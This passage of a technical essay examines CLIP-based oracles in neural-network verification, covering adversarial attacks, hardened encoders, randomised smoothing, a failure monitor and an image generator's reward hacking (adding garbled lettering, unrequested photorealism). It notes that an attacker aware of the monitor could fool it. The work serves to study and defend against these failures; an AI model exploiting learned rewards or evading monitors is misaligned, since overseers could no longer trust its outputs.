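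The guarantee no longer holds once the tested system influences which pictures the oracle receives. The simulated car that reversed through red lights created views that a test on ordinary forward driving would never include. Selecting pictures by their scores can also invalidate the guarantee. Suppose an image generator makes 1,000 pictures for each prompt, and the oracle picks the one with the highest score. If the oracle wildly overrates one picture in 1,000, about 63 per cent of prompts will produce at least one such picture (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and it will probably be selected. An error rate of 0.1 per cent in testing can therefore rise to about 63 per cent in use.

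Changing a shared encoder changes the oracle, so a validation result for one version of the encoder may not apply to the next. Hu and colleagues also randomised the weights of two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder. The damaged network then misclassified 4,676 pictures that CLIP got right, and the mapped vector was wrong on 4,271 of them, or 91 per cent. Random damage is much cruder than training, but the experiment shows that the mapped scores depend heavily on the encoder.

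### Sampling a region is not covering it

A proof covers every input in a region, and no number of samples can show that the oracle is right on all of them. If the oracle is right on 3,000 inputs drawn at random from the region, it is probably wrong on less than 0.1 per cent of the region, but a single wrong input may be enough to hide a violation.

Random noise barely affects CLIP, but directed changes of the same size defeat it. A random sample of images close to a photograph would therefore make them look safe. Similarly, in the boxes in CLIP's vector space, the solver refuted even the comparisons that had passed the 95 per cent filter.

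### Testing the network that passed

In a more informative test, the developers look for hidden violations in the trained network's answers. For the truck rule, they would collect new pictures on which the network answers "truck" and the oracle scores wheels above ears, then ask people whether any wheels are visible. The written rule holds on all these pictures, so each one without visible wheels is a hidden violation. The developers can ignore trucks whose wheels the oracle missed, because those errors only produce spurious counterexamples.

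Suppose they want 95 per cent confidence that hidden violations make up less than a given share of these passes. The number of pictures they need depends on how many hidden violations turn up:

| Hidden violations found | Pictures needed for a limit of 1% | Pictures needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Testers have to choose the sample size in advance. If they keep adding pictures until the result looks good enough, the true confidence is lower than 95 per cent. They also need more pictures if the labels are imperfect. If people overlook one violation in five, finding no violations in 3,000 pictures shows only that the violation rate is below 0.125 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

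Testing the stop sign rule this way takes much more labelling. Its hidden violations are among the pictures where the oracle outputs "no" and the car drives on, and these include nearly every picture of an open road. If one picture in 100 shows a stop sign, a limit of one hidden violation per 1,000 signs means one per 100,000 pictures. People would have to label about 300,000 pictures without finding any. It takes less labelling to locate signs without the oracle, for example from a city's records, and run both models on pictures of 3,000 of them. But those records would leave out temporary signs at roadworks, which are probably among the hardest for both models.

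The test needs repeating after each round of training, since both the network's failures and a shared encoder may have changed. Each round also needs new pictures, because developers will usually train on the violations they find. Over ten rounds, separate tests at 95 per cent confidence could give at least one wrong limit up to 40 per cent of the time, if the rounds are independent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* points out that the exact formula, unlike the rule of three, works for any confidence level. At 99.5 per cent per round, which keeps the overall risk to about 5 per cent, a limit of 0.1 per cent requires

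−ln(0.005) / 0.001 ≈ 5,300

pictures without a hidden violation. Ten rounds would take 53,000 pictures, or about 150 hours of labelling at ten seconds each. A carmaker could easily afford that.

Research on reward models supports testing an oracle by training new networks on it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* argues that researchers have mostly judged a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it, and that the reward may fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. The paper shows such failures in simple simulated environments and calls for more evaluations that involve retraining. For an oracle, developers could train several new networks on the written rule and have people label a sample of their passes. If hidden violations were common, the developers would know not to train the final network on that rule.

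### Rejecting a bad oracle is cheap

Testing an oracle in advance is still useful, because an afternoon of labelling can expose a bad one. If an oracle is wrong on 10 per cent of pictures, the chance that it gets all 50 pictures in a random sample right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

Developers can reject a single concept in the same way, and "text" is an obvious candidate. Hu and colleagues again found it weak, even on trucks that the ResNet18 classified correctly. They also found "metallic > tail" weak. But they used the same data, tested network and type of CLIP encoder as Mangal and colleagues, so this is less independent confirmation than it may seem.

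An alignment map can also fail a quick test. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, mapped internal vectors into CLIP's space and back through a second map, then used linear models trained on human-labelled pictures to check whether each concept survived. On one set of pictures, the ResNet18's score for horns went from 0.77 to 0.65 and its score for wings from 0.11 to 0.18, so the two remained clearly distinct. With VGG19, an older network, horns fell from 0.99 to 0.44 and wings rose from almost 0 to 0.33, which makes that map unsuitable for comparing horns with wings. (The paper's caption describes pictures with wings and no horns, but the scores suggest the opposite.)

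The ResNet18's result supports its map less strongly. Canizales and colleagues report that all their checks hold, but they report the tolerances they needed instead of fixing them beforehand. For the ResNet18's wings, the tolerance was about 65 per cent. The check also starts from the network's own internal vector, so it can't detect mistakes the encoder has already made.

Rejecting concepts helps only when the specification doesn't need them. Developers can leave "text" out of a rule about trucks and use wheels instead, but a rule about stop signs needs an oracle that detects stop signs, including the small, dark and half-covered ones where it is most likely to fail.

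## Which changes to the oracle or the check reduce the gap, and at what cost?

Developers who can't leave a weak concept out of a rule have to improve the oracle or change the check around it. Most published methods make the oracle harder to attack, some by a large margin, but few help with ordinary cues such as a road or a printed word. Filtering out unrealistic inputs, a common measure, can hide more violations than it exposes.

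### Training the encoder on attacked pictures

In *adversarial fine-tuning*, developers attack an encoder during training and adjust its weights until the attack works less well. An early method for CLIP, TeCoA, trained the encoder to match attacked ImageNet pictures with their correct captions. This made it less accurate on other kinds of pictures. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did without captions and labels. Their method, FARE, minimises

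max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is a training picture, z is an altered version of it, φ₀ is the original image encoder and φ is the one in training. Projected gradient descent searches for the z whose vector φ(z) is furthest from φ₀(x), and training then adjusts φ to bring φ(z) closer to φ₀(x). Two passes through ImageNet were enough, and they took about 0.2 per cent of the computation used for CLIP's original training.

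The table gives average accuracy for the ViT-L/14 encoder on 13 datasets that played no part in the fine-tuning.

| Encoder | Ordinary pictures | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

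This is a big improvement, but an attack at 2/255 still overturns about 36 per cent of the answers that the better FARE encoder gets right on ordinary pictures (1 − 43.1/67.0), so a solver that searched around photographs would still find adversarial examples near many of them. A stronger attack might succeed more often. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, the attack was much less effective with 500 steps than with 10,000, so a short test can make a weak encoder look safe.

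The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures depends heavily on their subject. On STL10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 was 98.5 per cent accurate, compared with 99.3 for the original. On satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 62.6 to 25.4 per cent. A rule about trucks might therefore lose very little accuracy with this encoder, but a rule about land use would need a different oracle.

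Results on PCAM, the set of tissue images with two classes, show how a robustness score can mislead. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 classified 50.0 per cent of ordinary images correctly, and 50.2 per cent of attacked ones at both attack strengths. It probably puts nearly every image in the same class, so attacks rarely change its answer, just as they could never change the answer of an oracle that always outputs "no".

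In the test closest to an oracle's job, LLaVA had to say whether a named object was in a picture. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false reports, fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 and 76.3 with the two FARE encoders. F1 doesn't separate the two errors, so we can't tell whether a rule would have more hidden violations or more spurious counterexamples.

FARE also keeps the original encoder's spurious cues. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine between a picture and any caption changes by at most

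2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

Training a new encoder to reproduce CLIP's original vectors, even for slightly altered pictures, lets people replace CLIP's encoder without retraining the systems built on it. But it also preserves CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP scores "wheels" above "ears" for a picture of a container beside a motorway, a perfectly trained replacement would give the same scores to that picture and to every slightly altered version of it. In practice training is imperfect, and the vectors shift. If a vector shifts by 5 per cent of its length, the bound allows the cosine to change by up to 0.1, which could reverse many comparisons, but the training objective doesn't favour reversals that correct CLIP's mistakes.

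### Changing one letter

LEAF, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, applies the same idea to CLIP's text encoder. It changes a character in a caption and trains the encoder to keep the resulting vector close to that of the original caption. To find a damaging change quickly, it tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the position with the largest effect, and then tries 50 random characters there.

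LEAF rejects changes that create new English words, because changing one letter can turn "ears" into "cars", and an encoder that gave both words the same vector would be useless for the truck rule. Without this restriction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7 per cent before the text training to 65.5 per cent after it.

| Hardened encoders (ViT-L/14) | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 | News topics, ordinary | News topics, one character changed |
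|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Hardening the text encoder as well as the image encoder lowers accuracy on ImageNet by about two points. That is probably not worth it for a specification, because the developers write the captions themselves and can check the spelling. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that change the picture and the caption together.

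### Counterattacks

Xing and colleagues leave CLIP's weights unchanged and alter each picture just before CLIP classifies it. Their method relies on the "false stability" of attacked pictures, whose vectors move unusually little when a small amount of random noise is added. The method adds such noise and measures how far the picture's vector moves. If it moves by at least 20 per cent of its length, the method treats the picture as unattacked and classifies the noisy version. Otherwise, it changes each value in the picture by up to 4/255 to push the vector as far as possible from where it started, to try to undo the attack. This doesn't require the correct label.

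Two such steps raised average accuracy on 16 datasets from 2.7 to 39.2 per cent against attacks at 1/255, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 61.5 to 59.8 per cent. Five steps raised average accuracy from 0.09 to 20.6 per cent against attacks at 4/255, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 56.0 per cent. The loss on ordinary pictures was much larger on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 59.7 to 49.4 per cent with two steps and to 34.0 per cent with five. Every suspicious picture also takes extra computation.

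Counterattacks can make a hardened encoder more accurate under attack. Xing and colleagues trained their own FARE encoder on a smaller set of pictures, and counterattacks raised its accuracy against attacks of size 1/255 from 20.0 to 33.9 per cent. Without counterattacks, it did much worse against these attacks than the FARE encoders of Schlarmann and colleagues did against stronger ones, so the benefit of FARE evidently depends on the training recipe and the encoder.

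In these tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but did not know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for a particular defence have defeated earlier defences of this kind. A solver is even harder to defend against because it works from a complete description of the oracle. If the developers include the counterattack in the formula, the solver will search for pictures on which the counterattack fails, but if they leave it out, the proof will apply to a different oracle from the one they use.

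### A certificate that the answer won't change

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a certain size. Developers make many copies of a picture, add different Gaussian noise to each, run the oracle on all of them and take the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every picture within a distance

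R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

of the original. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to all colour values.

Take σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

A distance of 0.32, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture, allows each value to change by 0.32/√150,528 ≈ 0.0008, or about 0.2 of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacks that ruin CLIP's accuracy change every value by a whole step, a distance of about 1.52.

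A larger radius requires more noisy copies or stronger noise. If the oracle gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies, the rule of three puts p_A above 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 0.69, or 0.45 of a step. To cover a whole step, the oracle would have to give the same answer on about five billion copies of a single picture. Developers could add more noise instead, but with p_A = 0.9 they would need σ = 1.19, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Even σ = 0.25 equals 64 steps. The strongest Gaussian noise in the tests by Maharana and colleagues cut CLIP's accuracy to about 38 per cent, so developers would probably have to train the oracle on noisy pictures first.

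The certificate shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If "wheels" outscores "ears" on 90 per cent of the noisy copies of the container by the motorway, that wrong answer gets the same radius of 0.32.

Suppose a person confirms that a photograph shows a stop sign, and the smoothed oracle outputs "yes". The sign is still visible and the output is still "yes" everywhere within R, so the missing premise C(x) → O(x) holds throughout this small region. The developers then only have to prove that the car brakes everywhere in it. But that is an ordinary local robustness proof, which they could have attempted with the person's label and no oracle.

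### Adding a second oracle

Another option is to use two oracles and apply the stop sign rule if either outputs "yes":

(O₁(x) or O₂(x)) → A(x)

If the rule applies whenever either oracle detects the sign, an oracle error hides a violation only when both miss it. In the truck rule, where the oracle comes after the arrow, the developers would require both oracles to score wheels above ears. Each change makes the written rule harder to satisfy, so for a given network it can't create a hidden violation, however bad the second oracle is. But it creates more spurious counterexamples, because an error by either oracle can cause one. A majority vote or an average of scores could still create hidden violations, because a bad oracle can override a good one.

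How much a second oracle helps depends on the errors it shares with the first. In the example of the thousand stop signs, one oracle with independent errors hid 1.2 of the car's 40 failures. A second with the same miss rate would reduce this to 40 × 0.03² ≈ 0.04. When both the oracle and the car had most of their trouble with the same 100 hard signs, one oracle hid 9.7 failures. A second that misses 27 of those hard signs would leave

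36 × 0.27² ≈ 2.6

hidden, and a third would leave about 0.7. These figures still assume that the oracles' errors are independent within the group of hard signs. If a branch hides a sign from every model, another oracle does nothing for it.

Measurements in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* suggest that two quite different models can share more errors than chance would predict. CLIP misclassified 18 of the 163 test pictures that the ResNet18 got wrong. CLIP's overall error rate was 1.21 per cent, so if the errors were independent, the overlap would have been about two pictures. Some of the 18 may have wrong labels or show two classes at once, which would count against both models. Even so, an overlap nine times larger than expected is a good reason not to multiply the models' error rates to estimate how often both fail. Encoders trained on similar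 web captions probably share more errors, since they could have learned the same cues.

Two systems that look separate can also share an encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use different language models, but both use CLIP's image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA pictures they had altered to fool OpenFlamingo. LLaVA scored 25.5 for describing them, compared with 115.5 for ordinary pictures. With the hardened FARE encoder, it scored 115.9 on the altered pictures, so an attack on ordinary CLIP did not carry over. A hardened encoder could therefore be a useful second oracle against such attacks, although its training, by design, preserves the original encoder's mistakes on ordinary pictures.

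An attacker can also target all the oracles at once. The earlier estimate for two unrelated models extends to larger groups if the attacker moves each colour value in the direction that helps against the most models. With nine models, each output then changes about 27 per cent as much as in an attack on that model alone, so the attacker needs an ε about 3.7 times as large. By this estimate, if nine oracles each fail at 1/255, an attacker can make them all fail together at less than 4/255. Running nine oracles takes nine times as much computation as running one.

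### The filter is another oracle

The autoencoder that Xie and colleagues use to exclude unrealistic inputs is an oracle in the "if" part, so it can hide violations on genuine pictures that it copies badly. It also gives little protection against adversarial examples. Suppose it reproduces each colour value of a photograph with an error of 0.05, so that the distance between the photograph and its copy is 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19.4. A threshold that accepts most photographs might be 25. Changing every value by 1/255 moves the picture by about 1.5. If the copy stays roughly the same, the distance is at most about 21, and the altered picture passes. If the copy would change too much, an attacker can use the autoencoder's gradient to search for a change that fools the tested network, the oracle and the autoencoder together.

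Lowering the threshold would exclude more altered pictures, but also more genuine ones. Some defences instead use a generative model to "purify" a picture before classifying it, but attacks designed for these defences can get round them, as Xing and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. A purifier could also cause errors, for example by replacing a stop sign half covered by branches with more branches.

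For some changes to an image, such as darkening, developers can define the realistic inputs with arithmetic instead of a learned filter. They can multiply every value in a photograph by any number between 0.5 and 1, and a person can look at the darkest version to confirm that the sign is still visible. The proof then covers only darkened versions of the original photographs, not every realistic picture.

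### A monitor built from past failures

Developers can also try to detect the remaining failures while the network runs. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that does this for their ResNet18. It uses the alignment map to compute 324 comparisons between concepts for each new picture. For each class, it stores one profile of the comparisons that usually hold when the network is right and another of those that usually hold when it is wrong. If a new picture's results overlap more with the second profile, the monitor flags it. This takes little computation because CLIP's image encoder doesn't have to run.

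In their introduction, Hu and colleagues report a detection accuracy of about 80 per cent for both attacked pictures and ordinary misclassifications, but the overall results in their table vary more. All the attacks below could change each value by at most 8/255. FAB and FGSM are two other standard attacks.

| What the monitor had to detect | Detected | Normal pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
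| PGD attack | 67.8% | 20.8% |
| FAB attack | 68.3% | 5.0% |
| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 5.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 15.3% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 4.9% |

The last row is hard to interpret because the paper also reports detection rates of 50 to 100 per cent for individual classes, which can't average 16.3 per cent. Perhaps the overall figure comes from using one profile for all classes. The test included only about 40 misclassified pictures, or four per class, so none of these rates is precise. For horses and similar animals, the monitor detected half the mistakes but also flagged 92 per cent of the correct answers.

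If the overall figure is right, the monitor would be little help with ordinary mistakes. In 10,000 pictures, the ResNet18 would make about 327 errors, of which the monitor would flag 53 and miss 274. It would also flag about 474 correct answers, so roughly nine out of ten warnings would be false.

The results for attacks are better, but Hu and colleagues built the profiles from three quarters of the pictures and tested the monitor on the remaining quarter, using the same kinds of attack. They did not test an attacker who knows about the monitor. Copying a typical truck's internal vector is enough to fool the mapped oracle, and it would also make all 324 comparisons look typical.

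### Vetoing the exploits that somebody has found

When people discover how a network exploits a learned score, they can build a detector for that exploit and use it in the next round of training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for an image generator. The main reward model was trained on about five million human votes between pairs of pictures, and a checklist was added to score whether each picture contained what the prompt asked for. An examination of 205 failures of the trained generator then found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it made pictures photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style.

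Another learned model checked new pictures for these two faults. If z is the preference reward, scaled so that an average picture gets 0, and v is 1 when the checker finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the generator receives

z − v · max(z, 0)

A faulty picture with z = 1.2 gets 0, while a faulty picture with z = −0.5 keeps −0.5. Satisfying the checker only lets the generator keep the reward it would have had without the checker.

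With this one-sided veto, an AI judge preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original generator's in 63.5 per cent of comparisons. The rate was only 52.6 per cent when Ban and colleagues instead added a separate reward for passing the checks, probably because this gave the generator a new score to exploit. The rate was 55.9 per cent when they applied the veto to every prompt, including those for which lettering or photorealism was appropriate.

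However, the generator did no better overall with the veto than without any checks for exploits, when its rate was 64.2 per cent. The difference of 0.7 points is well within chance for 1,000 prompts. The veto seems to have replaced some failures with others. The generator clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts without the veto and on 234 with it, but only 92 prompts were the same. Some of the difference between the two sets of prompts is probably chance too, since Ban and colleagues trained each version only once. Averaging the weights of the two versions raised the rate to 66.0 per cent.

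In the truck rule, where false alarms hide violations, the developers could cancel the verdict "wheels > ears" whenever the word "wheels" is visible in the picture. This makes the rule stricter, so for a given network a faulty word detector could only add spurious counterexamples, and few real trucks have that word on them. Cancelling the verdict whenever asphalt is visible would add far more spurious counterexamples, because most trucks stand on roads. In the stop sign rule, cancelling a "yes" would hide more violations, so the developers would instead have to treat a doubtful picture, such as a very dark one, as if it contained a sign, which would also add spurious counterexamples.

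Either way, someone has to find the exploits first, and the list of known exploits may not suit the next network. Ban and colleagues trained a second generator, Ideogram-4, with a similar reward and saw no clear exploits, so they built no detectors for it. But training could badly damage Ideogram-4's ability to write legible text, so they had to add a separate reward to preserve it.
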